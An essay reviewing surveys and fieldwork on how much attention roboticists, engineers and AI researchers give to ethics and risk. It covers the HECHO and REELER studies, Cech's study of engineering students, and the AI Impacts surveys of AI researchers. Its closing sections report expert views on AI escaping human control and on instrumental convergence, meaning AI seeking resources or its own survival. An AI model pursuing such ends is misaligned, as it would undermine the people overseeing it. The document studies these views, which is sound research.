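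Arkin's Army-funded project included both the survey and the design of an "artificial conscience" to make lethal robots obey the laws of war. One set of survey questions covered military roles such as sentry duty and crowd control, with the stipulation that the autonomous robot would operate under the same rules of engagement as a soldier. On average, 53% of the roboticists accepted the robot in these roles. Engineers who doubted that a robot could follow the rules had to set that doubt aside to answer, so the 53% is a poor measure of confidence in real machines.

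### Hackers

The clearest contrast between stated concern and spending comes from a survey on robot cybersecurity by Alias Robotics, a robot security company, and the research organisation Joanneum Research. A hacked robot can leak data or move in ways its operator didn't intend, so poor security can defeat otherwise effective safety measures. In preliminary results from 43 responses, respondents rated the importance of robot cybersecurity at eight out of ten on average.

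Almost three quarters (73%) said their organisations were willing to invest in protecting their robots from hackers, but only 26%, or about 11 of the 43 respondents, had done so that year. Also, 73% thought they had invested too little. About half (51%) had found weaknesses in their robots, and 9% had seen or suspected an attack. These respondents knew about a danger, considered it important and mostly admitted they had done too little about it. This supports the charge of inaction better than anything in the three academic surveys.

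The survey is still weak evidence about the industry. Alias Robotics has a commercial interest in showing that robot makers underinvest in security, and people who already care about security are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it. University staff were the largest group, at 34%, and may not control any security budget. Alias Robotics also concluded that established companies generally perceive less risk, but only 14% of the respondents, about six people, came from large companies.

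A manufacturer's record of fixing security flaws would be harder to dismiss than its staff's answers to a survey. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) charts how many days passed before publicly registered vulnerabilities in robots from ABB, MiR and Universal Robots were mitigated. These delays are evidence of how concerned a company is about security, although some flaws take longer to fix than others.

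Asked about worries beyond security, respondents to the Alias Robotics survey most often mentioned lost jobs (58%), followed by the loss of human contact (40%). About 35% mentioned something like Skynet, the computer network that turns against humanity in the *Terminator* films.

### What robotics papers mention

Research papers offer a check on these answers, because researchers choose whether to mention risks in them. Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research*, searched the titles of 34,373 papers from ICRA and IROS, the two largest robotics conferences, for words such as "ethics", "privacy", "moral" and "unemployment". Their yearly figures up to 2017 total 51 matches, about one for every 670 papers.

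Few authors would put a secondary concern in a title, so a search of titles alone misses some papers that mention ethics. Where Prates and colleagues also had abstracts, only 11.5% of the papers with an ethics word in the abstract had one in the title. If the same were true of robotics, about 440 abstracts (51 ÷ 0.115) would have contained an ethics word, which is still only 1.3% of the papers. This estimate is rough because the abstracts came from AI conferences.

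The search shows little about physical safety because its word list left out "safety", "risk" and "harm". A paper on how to stop a robot arm before it hits someone would not count. As a measure of interest in wider ethics, the search gives a surprising result. Of the 51 matches, 27 date from 2003 to 2009 and only six from 2011 to 2017, although new codes of robot ethics were appearing in those years. Some of this work may have moved to workshops and specialist conferences, which the search did not cover and where most people at the main sessions could easily have missed it.

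A newer and much larger count, *The Sustainability Gap in Robotics* (2026), used a language model to read the full text of nearly 50,000 robotics papers from 2015 to early 2026. About 6% mentioned any social impact, a share that hardly changed over the decade. The number of such papers still rose a great deal because the field grew so fast. The repository received 80 robotics papers in the first quarter of 2015 and more than 3,100 in the first quarter of 2026. A sentence about how robots will help older people counts as a social impact too, so the 6% does not measure concern about risk. The model may have misread some papers, although three other models produced similar overall patterns.

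Roboticists do write about danger as a reason to build robots, which they often say can take over "dull, dirty and dangerous" work. In *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous*, Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues (2026) examined publications from 1980 to 2024 that used this idea, and found that only 2.7% defined it and 8.7% gave concrete examples of such work. Many of the publications thus invoked the dangers of this work but said very little about what they were.

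Papers on robots for close contact with people seem to discuss ethics more often. *Past, Present, and Future* (2024), a review of research on emotionally responsive robots for well-being, found some mention of ethical implications in 41% of papers. That is much higher than 6%, but the two reviews looked for different things. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) identified 43 papers about values, and their number had increased over time. Without a total for the whole field, it is unclear whether that increase simply reflects the field's growth.

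A brief search found no count of papers that discuss safety or harm at HRI, the main conference on human-robot interaction, or at CoRL, the Conference on Robot Learning. *What and How Are We Reporting in HRI?* (2022) reviewed 174 HRI papers from 2019 to 2021, but looked at how they reported participants' recruitment, pay and gender. *Whose Safety?* (2026) measured safety and ethics research in 69,290 papers, none from a robotics conference. Low counts also occur outside robotics. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) found that only two of 100 machine-learning papers mentioned a possible negative impact.

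Researchers may have considered risk even if their paper leaves it out, because conference papers are short and a laboratory may keep its risk assessment in a separate file. Conversely, they may include a sentence on ethics only to please a reviewer.

### People who did not answer

The surveys can show that certain attitudes exist among roboticists, but not how common they are, because none used a random sample. Missing answers could also change the results within the groups that researchers approached. Eight of the 29 students in Genoa declined to take part. If all eight had taken part and seen nothing wrong with deploying the unready drone, the share who recognised the problem would have been 69% instead of 95%.

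Missing answers could also make roboticists look less worried than they are. In Moshkina and Arkin's survey, 87 people gave incomplete responses, and 43% of them stopped when the questions about using soldiers and robots in war began. Moshkina and Arkin suspected that the subject made these people uncomfortable. If so, the survey lost some of the strongest opponents of lethal robots, and its acceptance figures are too high.

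Few engineers who build commercial robots took part in any of the three academic surveys, although they make many of the decisions that affect the public. The surveys also provide little evidence about overconfidence, since none included a question about how likely respondents' own robots were to fail. In a better survey, researchers would pick roboticists at random from company staff lists and conference programmes, ask each of them to forecast how often their current robot will fail in a year of use, and then count the failures.

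## What becomes of ethics and safety in the daily work of building robots?

Anthropologists and sociologists have watched roboticists at work, partly to see whether ethics comes up without a survey question to prompt it. Most of the roboticists they met took physical safety seriously and sympathised with the people their robots would affect, but rarely thought it was their job to consider the wider effects.

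The largest of these studies is REELER (Responsible Ethical Learning with Robotics), a three-year project that the European Union funded from January 2017. Cathrine Hasse, an anthropologist at Aarhus University in Denmark, coordinated it. Its researchers did fieldwork on 11 types of robot in 13 European countries and held 160 interviews with robot makers and the people their robots would affect, according to the project's own report on the EU's CORDIS website, *Periodic Reporting for period 2*. They published the results in *Perspectives on Robots*. Their main finding was a "clear gap" between the people who fund and develop robots and those who are supposed to use them. With only about 15 interviews for each type of robot, the project is better evidence of how the gap arises than of how common it is.

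For *Toward a pragmatic and social engineering ethics*, Sorenson (2019) spent five months among the developers of an industrial robot cell (a robot and the equipment around it) in a Danish project called HECHO. She followed the cell through conference rooms, workshops, factory floors and lunch rooms, and interviewed programmers, engineers, factory managers and integrators. She describes how common each view was with words such as "most" and "many", and doesn't give numbers.

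Three smaller studies cover other kinds of robot. *What Norms Are Social Robots Reflecting?* (Tanqueray and Larsson, 2023) combines a week of observation at HRI 2021, the human-robot interaction conference, with video interviews of one to two hours with three developers. The conference was online because of the pandemic, so Tanqueray, who did the observing, saw presentations rather than laboratories. *What we Learn on the Streets* (Dobrosovestnova and Weiss, 2024) draws on three interviews of about an hour each at the Estonian offices of Starship, whose robots deliver orders along pavements. The interviewees, one of them a co-founder, asked to approve the material before publication, which may have kept out unflattering remarks. For *Integrating Roboticist Values into a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Humanoid Robots*, Cheon and Su analysed archived interviews instead of doing fieldwork.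 They used 27 interviews with pioneers who had worked on humanoid robots, taken from an oral history of more than 90 roboticists.

### Ethics as a safety check

When Sorenson asked about ethics, the engineer in charge of all robot development at his institute mimed ticking a box and told her it was "not relevant". He considered a machine ethical if it met the safety regulations and carried the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements.

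Other engineers on the project also took ethics to mean physical safety. A software engineer told Sorenson that the team had to change anything that raised a safety concern, and that it did so. This was his own account, but it counts against the charge of indifference, at least about injuries.

A machine can meet every safety rule and still make someone's job worse. The only harm of this kind the engineers could think of was job loss, but they considered the matter settled once someone had decided to automate. A professor on the project assured Sorenson that they were preserving jobs.

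Professional codes gave the engineers little help with anything less obvious. Under the IEEE's code, members are to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". Sorenson objects that this describes an attitude but no action an engineer could take. She adds that many codes are written with cases such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in mind, when the 1986 launch went ahead despite engineers' objections. An engineer who would speak up before a disaster may not think of choosing a control panel as an ethical decision. Sorenson also cites research in which telling engineers to follow a code did not change how they made decisions. Safety standards have more effect on daily work because they include tests that a machine can fail.

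Cheon and Su found a similar emphasis among the humanoid pioneers, who discussed safety far more than any other value and usually meant the physical safety of users. They said very little else about values or ethics. Cheon and Su suggest that this may be their key finding, but it is weak evidence. The interviewers asked about the pioneers' youth, careers, research problems and hopes for future robots, so many may not have mentioned ethics because nobody raised it. One pioneer said he had begun working with lawyers and philosophers, and found such collaborations the most exciting part of the field.

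Social robots are rarely heavy enough to hurt anyone, so their developers have less need for a safety check. The three developers Tanqueray interviewed knew of no law or guideline to inform their designs except the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. One complained that it made her research harder. Another joked that his robot had a random button on it because of the law, and that he did not know why. The button may have been an emergency stop.

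Not all of these developers liked being left to themselves. One compared her position with that of a doctor, who has strict regulations for guidance. Another wanted more lawyers in the discussion and asked, "where is the rest of the world?" At the conference, a team of roboticists presented work on BS 8611, the British standard for ethical design, and argued that the standard matched neither roboticists' practices nor users' idea of an ethical robot. Tanqueray and Larsson concluded that developers fall back on one another's judgement. The interviews show that a published standard may not reach the people it was written for, though three interviews are too few to show how many developers are unaware of the rules.

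### Passing responsibility along

The engineers Sorenson interviewed recognised more harms once she described some. In a second round of interviews, she told them stories from other HECHO engineers and from the professional literature, and they answered with cases from their own careers. They still did not accept responsibility for such harms. A system integrator told her, "Of course I would feel bad, but I wouldn't feel responsible."

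When she asked who was responsible, the software developers pointed to the integrators, who pointed to the customer, who pointed to the government. Each had some justification, since a programmer who works to a specification can't rewrite it and a factory manager doesn't set national policy on automation. But nobody in this chain had to act. Factory safety standards also divide duties between companies, but they specify each one. None of the engineers accepted a similar duty to find out whether operators would be worse off.

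One young robot consultant said he would rather not work on projects that might cost people their jobs, but his company assigned his projects. He had never considered what would happen if he refused one, and expected a colleague would do the work instead. He was probably right, so if he followed a code of ethics that required him to take a stand, he would risk his position for little effect.

Sorenson thinks the engineers nevertheless underestimated their influence. They described a tidy process in which other people made the important decisions at the start and engineers carried them out, but she saw the engineers make decisions throughout. For example, they discussed which LEDs should show operators the state of the cell, changed them, and then discussed them again. In these discussions they talked about how the cell worked, not about its effects on operators or the workplace.

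The engineers had some power over details, such as what an operator sees and how easily she can interrupt the machine, but much less over its purpose, its price and the number of staff the factory would keep. It is therefore fair to accuse them of inaction for neglecting the operator when they chose the lights, but less fair to blame them for the customer's decision to automate.

Specialisation makes it even harder for anyone to feel responsible for the whole robot. One of the pioneers in Cheon and Su's study complained that every specialist on a team thought their own part was the most important, so the team could not make decisions.

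REELER's main policy recommendation was that robot projects add "alignment experts", whose job would include bringing in the views of the people a robot affects. This would give somebody the duty that everyone in HECHO passed to someone else. However, engineers who already leave such questions to the customer could leave them to the alignment expert instead, unless the expert had a say in the design. The proposal would also create jobs for social scientists, so REELER's researchers had a stake in it.

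### Imagined users

Developers who have no duty to consider users may never meet them. CORDIS's *Analysing impact of robotics on daily working life* reported Hasse's argument that robots suit their workplaces poorly when developers design them without involving the people who will use them or work beside them. REELER also counted as affected those who may never see a robot, such as a worker who loses a job to one elsewhere. That makes the standard of involving affected people hard to meet, since no company could interview everyone its robot might distantly affect.

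Drawings of a robot design can also leave out much about the people involved. *Ethics and inscription in social robot design* (Wallace, 2019) examines the images in 277 papers from four years of a conference on social robotics. In one paper, a photograph taken from above shows an educator, an autistic child and a robot. A diagram beside it shows all three as ovals and marks the angle between two lines of sight with a Greek letter. Wallace argues that the diagram leaves out how the people relate to one another and why, and keeps only what suits a calculation.

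He concedes that this can seem entirely reasonable in computer science, and it is hard to see how else a robot could detect shared attention, since its software needs something to measure. The danger is that researchers may later judge the robot a success because it measures the angle correctly, without asking whether it helped the child.

Developers sometimes consult the people their robots will affect. Tanqueray saw a presentation on a robot for children in hospital, whose developers had asked medical staff what they needed, shown them a prototype and asked the children for their thoughts. One of Tanqueray's interviewees instead tried out her own ideas on colleagues, and did so more during the pandemic. Colleagues are convenient test subjects, but they know how robots work, and a robot is unlikely to frighten or confuse them.

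Starship's staff had thought about strangers more carefully than REELER's finding might suggest. They avoided the word "user" because only about 1% of their robots' interactions were formal ones that the company knew anything about. Most of the others were with passers-by, drivers and cyclists who had no relationship with the company. The staff had considered how a robot might make an older person fall, how often this could happen and how to prevent it. In most places the company operated, they had also talked to disabled people, because neither a wheelchair nor a robot can easily get off a kerb to let the other pass.

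Safety also limited what the robots could do. Research suggests that a robot best signals what it is about to do by moving, but extra movement near people can be dangerous, so Starship's engineers often used lights instead.

But Starship's staff heard some groups more easily than others. An interviewee described disabled people as "much more vocal" than other groups. Dobrosovestnova and Weiss suspect that human delivery couriers, whose work the robots might take over, received less attention, though no interviewee told them this.

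The company also found it easier to act on problems it could count. Staff weighed how often something happened and how much it mattered against the cost of changing the robot. When people damaged the robots' LED flags, staff had a clear number and set about making the flags cheaper. There is no such number when a pedestrian merely dislikes sharing the pavement with a robot.

### How money changes a project

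Funding can redirect research without anyone deciding to change its purpose. Benjamin Kuipers, one of the computer scientists Singer quoted, described how this happens with military grants. A professor begins with a project nobody would object to. When the grant comes up for renewal, students depend on it, and the funder asks only that the proposal use a military example. At a later renewal, there is less money for pure research but some for applications the military needs. Eventually the professor is visiting commanders to persuade them that the technology will help in the field, and doing work he might have avoided early in his career.

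Kuipers's account is plausible because refusing at any one step would hurt the students immediately, while the possible harm is distant and uncertain. But it is one man's description of his colleagues' careers, and he refuses military funding himself. Some of those colleagues may instead have become more sympathetic to military work as they learned about it, and an observer could not easily tell the difference.

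Financial pressure was more direct in HECHO. Several engineers told Sorenson that everything they did in design had to add economic value. The project's plan also called for "hyper-flexible automation", and the engineers, buyers and funders negotiated what flexibility should mean as they chose components. Sorenson takes this as a sign that engineers can handle values well when those values are part of the project. She suggests connecting flexibility to the human value of inclusion by making the cell usable by smaller companies and less experienced operators.

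### A decision about sheet metal

A robot consultant told Sorenson about a case that involved most of these influences. He had helped to automate one small task in a factory where workers bent sheet metal into parts and typed in numbers from a design drawing. New software could enter the numbers automatically, which would leave the workers to load the metal and start the machine, but three years later they were still typing in the numbers themselves.

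Reducing how many numbers people type is unlikely to injure anyone, so engineers who equated ethics with physical safety had no reason to consider other ethical questions. The consultant was frustrated that the company had not asked its workers which tasks to automate, but he said that "the man with the money decides" and did not think it was his decision.

According to the consultant, the workers saw the typing as the moment when they used their skill to make a new product work, and found putting in the metal dull. Someone looking for efficiency would see the typing as a waste of time. Talking to the workers might have revealed this difference before anyone wrote the software. But the HECHO engineers had taken courses on regulations, safety and law and none on ethics, so their training had not covered asking what a task meant to the person doing it.

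Sorenson did not visit this factory. She heard the workers' reasons from the consultant, who had heard them partly from a manager. The software may also have been awkward to use, which the consultant would be less likely to mention because he had helped introduce it. If his account is right, though, consulting the workers would also have helped the customer, which had paid for a system its staff avoided.

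Better design would not have solved every case. Another engineer told Sorenson a story he had heard at a shipyard, where workers sabotaged a robot that welded pipes. They earned more for that difficult weld than for simpler ones, so the robot cut their pay. The engineer thought their behaviour "completely stupid", but he also said there would have been no problem if the company had done something about their pay. He was probably right that the employer had the remedy, because the robot would have reduced the workers' pay however well its makers designed it.

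### Does robotics turn away from ethics?

Karolina Zawieska, who also worked on REELER, reaches a harsher conclusion. In *Disengagement with ethics in robotics as a tacit form of dehumanisation* (2020), she argues, as a working hypothesis, that parts of the robotics community engage with ethics little or not at all, and that this avoidance contributes to a tacit dehumanisation inside and outside the field. She assumes that "ethical" essentially means "human", so that people who set ethics aside also lose sight of what it is to be human. She proposes "lived ethics", in which roboticists reflect on ethics and act on it themselves as well as using formal methods.

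Sorenson's fieldwork supports the claim that some roboticists disengage. One mechanical engineer told her that the people who build robots "just want to make cool robots, no matter what happens with them". This support is not independent, because Sorenson and Wallace belonged to the same project as Zawieska, REELER. CORDIS's *Responsible Ethical Learning with Robotics* lists articles by both among the project's publications. But Tanqueray and Larsson, who were not on the REELER team, also met developers who knew of hardly any rules for their work.

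The evidence for dehumanisation is much weaker. A system integrator in HECHO explained that a factory might prefer a robot that was slower than its staff because the robot took no lunch breaks and did not complain. This reasoning does treat workers as an inferior sort of machine. But most of the engineers expressed empathy and could describe in detail why a worker might take pride in a task, which would be difficult if they had stopped seeing workers as fully human.

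Zawieska's assumption also makes her hypothesis hard to disprove. If "ethical" means "human", anyone who leaves ethics out of a design has left out the human by definition, whatever they think of the people who will use it. To test the claim, a researcher would need a separate measure of how roboticists regard people, such as whether they credit factory workers with skill and judgement. The researcher could then compare teams that discuss ethics with teams that don't.

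Roboticists often reply to critics of this kind that outsiders misunderstand what robots can do. Fleres heard this repeatedly in the four European laboratories he studied, especially about policymakers. His respondents had some reason to complain, because the "electronic persons" in the proposal he had just described to them were very different from the machines they worked on. A Starship employee who tried to keep up with academic research on how people interact with robots found that little of it applied to robots on real streets. Tanqueray and Larsson also cite engineers who complained that AI guidelines ignored their expertise and made them responsible for social effects they had not been trained to assess.

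The reply answers speculation about what robots might become, but not the cases from the metalworking factory and the shipyard. Those machines did what their designers intended, and the trouble arose because the designers or their customers had misunderstood the workers. If Veruggio was right that roboticists themselves spread legends about superior machines, they are also partly to blame for outsiders' mistakes.

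### Is robotics worse than other engineering?

Sorenson's group included software developers, mechanical engineers and machinists, so its attitudes may be common among engineers in general. The best-known evidence on engineers comes from the sociologist Erin Cech, whose *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014) followed 326 engineering students at four American colleges from their first year until 18 months after graduation. She began in 2003, according to eCampus News' *Technology and a 'culture of disengagement'* (2014). Of the students, 47% were women, and 55% attended the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The rest attended Olin College, Smith College and the University of Massachusetts.

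Cech asked the students to rate how important three things were to a successful career, from 1 (very unimportant) to 5 (very important): professional and ethical responsibilities, understanding the consequences of technology, and understanding how people use machines. She also asked how important it was to them personally to improve society, help others in need, be active in their community and promote racial understanding, and combined these answers into a measure of social consciousness.

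The students' concern for public welfare fell significantly during their degrees and did not recover among those who took engineering jobs, according to *Culture of disengagement in engineering education*, UNC Charlotte's summary of the study.

The students did not become indifferent, however. Cech's regression results can be used to estimate the later answers of a white man at MIT from a family with the sample's average income, about $99,000. He would have rated professional and ethical responsibilities at about 4.0 out of 5, the consequences of technology at 3.8 and how people use machines at 3.6, all on the "important" side of the scale. He would have rated social consciousness at about 2.5, slightly on the "unimportant" side.

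The three career questions also measure how useful students think ethics is to a career, rather than how much they care about it. A student who learns that employers reward technical skill may think ethics less useful but care about it as much as before. Only the social consciousness questions measure what matters to students personally. Cech did not survey students in other subjects for comparison, so some of the decline may come from growing older or from college life in general.

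Cech blames a "culture of disengagement" in which engineers treat social and political concerns as irrelevant to "real" engineering, value technical skills above social ones, and believe that success simply reflects talent and effort. The first two attitudes were also present in HECHO, where a software engineer told Sorenson, "We're just trying to solve a technical problem."

Teaching might change this, though the evidence is mixed. Students who rated their programme's emphasis on ethical and social issues one point higher later showed about a quarter to a third of a point more concern on Cech's four measures. But students who already care about ethics may be more likely to notice it in their courses. The comparison between colleges suggests this, because the colleges differed in how strongly they emphasised these issues, but their students' views hardly differed.

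Cech told IEEE Spectrum, in *Engineering Education May Leave Students Apathetic About Social Issues*, that she suspects teaching ethics in a single course, separate from the technical content, may be part of the problem. She would rather include ethics in the technical courses. Some roboticists already teach ethics. Carme Torras of the robotics institute in Barcelona drew on a course she had developed when she wrote *Ethics of Social Robotics*, and Nourbakhsh has taught an ethics course at Carnegie Mellon. Such courses can't yet be universal, since few of the doctoral students in the Genoa study had any earlier training in ethics.

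Sorenson's interviews suggest a way to teach ethics to engineers. General questions about ethics were unproductive, but stories about real installations soon prompted engineers to recall their own. They still denied responsibility afterwards, so a good course may make engineers more sensitive to ethical issues without changing what they do on projects where the customer decides.

A repeat of Cech's study is under way at five California State University campuses. *Longitudinal Impact of Engineering Education on Sociopolitical Concern in a University System* (Wilson and Bowen, 2025) sets out a plan to put her questions to engineering students there every year from autumn 2025. The researchers chose this system because it serves many more working-class students and students of colour than the colleges in Cech's sample. They will also ask about military contractors, which have a visible presence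 on some campuses. At Long Beach, representatives of three such companies hold seven of the 36 seats on the engineering dean's advisory council. The survey could eventually help test Kuipers's worry about funding, but the researchers plan to tell students about each college's links with contractors, which may influence the answers.

None of these studies compares roboticists' and other engineers' answers to the same questions, so they cannot show whether robotics is worse. There are two reasons to expect that it is. A robot combines the work of many specialists, so each has more people to pass responsibility to, and the robot may work among people its designers never meet. On the other hand, robotics has had its own ethics movement for twenty years, which few other branches of engineering have.

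The careers of the humanoid pioneers suggest that much of the disengagement came from outside robotics. Most had trained in other kinds of engineering, and 17 of the 27 came into robotics by chance or by gradually widening their research. Only two entered the field relatively early, by taking a doctorate in it. The rest had learned what counted as part of the job in older branches of engineering, before they entered robotics.

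## How much attention do AI researchers give to risk?

Surveys of AI researchers have reached far more people than surveys of roboticists. In 2019, 2023 and 2024, about 70% of respondents said that AI safety research should have a higher priority. Yet by one estimate, about 2% of AI papers concern safety. This gap may reflect inaction, but researchers can want more safety research without being the right people to do it, and both figures depend on what counts as safety.

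### Refusing weapons work

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which software learns from data. They contacted 3,030 people in September and October 2019, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the questionnaire. Sixty-eight percent of respondents wanted AI safety to have a higher priority.

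The figure was 47% in a similar survey in 2016, but Zhang and colleagues used a different definition of safety, which may explain part of the rise. They defined it as making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Few engineers would object to that, and respondents did not have to say which other research should receive less money. Only 15% called themselves "very familiar" with AI safety, the answer meant for people who had worked on it.

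The questions about military work are more informative, because Zhang and colleagues also asked what respondents would do if their own organisation decided to do it. Fifty-eight per cent of respondents strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. Far fewer strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies (20%) or on military logistics (6%), so most objected to particular uses of AI rather than to all work for the armed forces.

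Among those who opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid taking part and 42% said they would resign or threaten to resign. That 42% amounts to 31% of everyone asked, which is a large share if they meant it. But they were predicting their own behaviour in a situation most had probably never faced.

AI workers' willingness to protest had been tested once in practice, in 2018, when some 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a computer vision project for the US Department of Defense. Google decided not to renew the contract, and 59% of Zhang's respondents supported that decision. The petition shows that AI workers will protest and that protest can change a company's plans, but signing a petition with thousands of colleagues is much safer than resigning.

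A majority (59%) also agreed that universities, companies and governments should practise pre-publication review, in which researchers seriously discuss a paper's ethical implications before releasing it. Respondents still valued openness, and 84% thought researchers must always share a general description of their methods. Only 22% said the same of the trained model, which other people can use directly. A laboratory could therefore withhold a dangerous model without breaking a rule that most respondents accepted.

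### The chance of extinction

AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project on the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers four times. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in December 2024. AI Impacts did not publish the results of the fourth survey until September 2026. Since 2023 it has invited authors from six leading conferences and journals instead of two.

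*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the results of the 2023 survey. The fullest press account of the fourth survey is *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

| Answers, in per cent | 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment: median | 5 | 10 |
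| The same: mean | 16.2 | 18.3 |
| Want safety research to have a higher priority | 70 | 72 |
| See the spread of false information as a substantial or extreme concern | 86 | 83 |
| See the manipulation of public opinion as a substantial or extreme concern | 79 | 77 |
| Would feel most optimistic if AI progress were slower | 35 | 34 |
| Would feel most optimistic if AI progress were faster | 38 | 34 |

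The median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment doubled, but opinion changed much less. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share answering 10% or more rises from just under half to just over half. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, depending on the wording. In December 2024, 51% did, for three wordings combined.

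The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high numbers. According to the survey quartiles given in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of the respondents in December 2024 put the risk at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more. More than 70% agreed about safety research, so Hanania goes too far in concluding that the field cannot agree on anything. But researchers disagree profoundly about extinction, and anyone who cites "what AI researchers think" about it is averaging very different views.

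In 2023, 68% of respondents thought that AI able to outdo people at every task was more likely to have good results than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as human extinction. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that Zhang's respondents had also been optimistic overall about AI's effect on humanity. These answers count against the charge of indifference, but they raise the question of why so many people work on a technology they think carries such a risk. Some may expect benefits large enough to justify it, and others may think that their own work adds nothing to the danger.

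More respondents worried about misinformation than about loss of control. In December 2024, between 69% and 72% saw serious cause for concern in dangerous groups gaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses, in authoritarian control of populations and in growing inequality, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Grace and colleagues note that respondents may be concerned about a scenario because they think it is likely or because they think it would be disastrous. It is not surprising that misinformation came first, since deepfakes already exist.

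### How wording changes the answers

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. In the general version, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and their mean answer was 16.2%. A second version covered only the next 100 years, and the mean was 14.4%, lower as expected for a narrower question.

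The third version asked about the same outcome happening because people could not control advanced AI. The mean rose to 19.4% and the median from 5% to 10%. These answers are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe and cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but random groups of several hundred people should have similar opinions. The wording probably helped respondents imagine how a disaster would happen. AI Impacts had found the same pattern in 2022.

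Another question had the opposite effect. All respondents had to assume that AI better than people at every task would exist, then divide 100% probability among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for extremely bad outcomes was only 9%, although the assumption should, if anything, have raised it. The median was again 5%. Having to leave room for good outcomes may have made respondents more moderate.

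Wording has an even larger effect on dates. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but put the same chance for every *occupation* at 2116. In December 2024 the two dates were 2042 and 2098. The gap is hard to explain, since an occupation consists of tasks, but AI Impacts asked other questions before the one about occupations, and these may have influenced the answers. Respondents also gave later dates when asked for the probability by a given year than when asked for the year matching a given probability.

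Karger and colleagues found an extreme example of such an effect when they asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in 2023. Some first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower than those of the other graduates by a factor of nearly a million.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace replies that a researcher who believed the risk was one in a million would enter 0% or 1%, and would be unlikely to enter 5%. This is a good answer to the idea that respondents were rounding, but a weaker one to the possibility that many people have no settled estimate and are influenced by the form of the question. The exact percentages therefore deserve little trust. The surveys are better evidence that many AI researchers, when asked, will not dismiss the risk.

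### Who answers

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. For the fourth survey, it wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, or 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents. Low response rates are normal for surveys of this size, but they would bias the results if worried researchers are more willing to reply.

If researchers who put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more had been twice as likely as everyone else to reply in December 2024, their true share of the field would be about 34%, rather than the 51% found among those who replied. If they had been three times as likely, it would still be about 26%.

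Grace gives several reasons to think the bias is smaller. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents were paid, which should have attracted some who had no interest in risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them.

Her best evidence is that the median estimate in 2023 was also 5% among people who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Campaigners for AI safety cannot have produced that result, although they could still have raised the mean, which is sensitive to very high answers.

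Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 paper). But women responded at about two thirds of the average rate, and they tended to expect less extreme outcomes, whether good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, but they gave higher estimates of the risk, so their low response rate would have lowered the overall estimates.

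For comparison, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the opinions of a truly self-selected group, people who came to an event on the subject at Harvard University. Before the event began, their median answer to a similar question was between 40% and 60%, so AI Impacts' respondents are clearly a different sort of group.

The surveys probably miss many employees of frontier AI laboratories, because these companies publish less and less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, has released interviews with 12 current and former employees of three such companies, but that it found them through its own contacts and admits they are not representative. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google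 DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that number absurdly high. The median answer in the fourth survey was also 10%.

The December 2024 answers were already more than 18 months old when they appeared. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews carried out a newer but much smaller survey of 103 researchers. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Sandle (2026), apparently describing the same survey in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, says that more than half favoured slowing or stopping development. Even for a random sample of 103 people, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points, so these answers cannot show that opinion has shifted since 2024.

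### Why experts disagree

Researchers may disagree about catastrophic risk because they think of AI differently. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that they fell into two groups. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that might escape control. Overall, 78% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

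Only 21% of the experts Field surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things along the way, such as resources or their own survival. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field suggests that better communication would help, but the unfamiliarity could be a result of the low concern, because people who find a danger far-fetched have little reason to read about it. His result shows that some experts reject the concern without knowing the main arguments for it.

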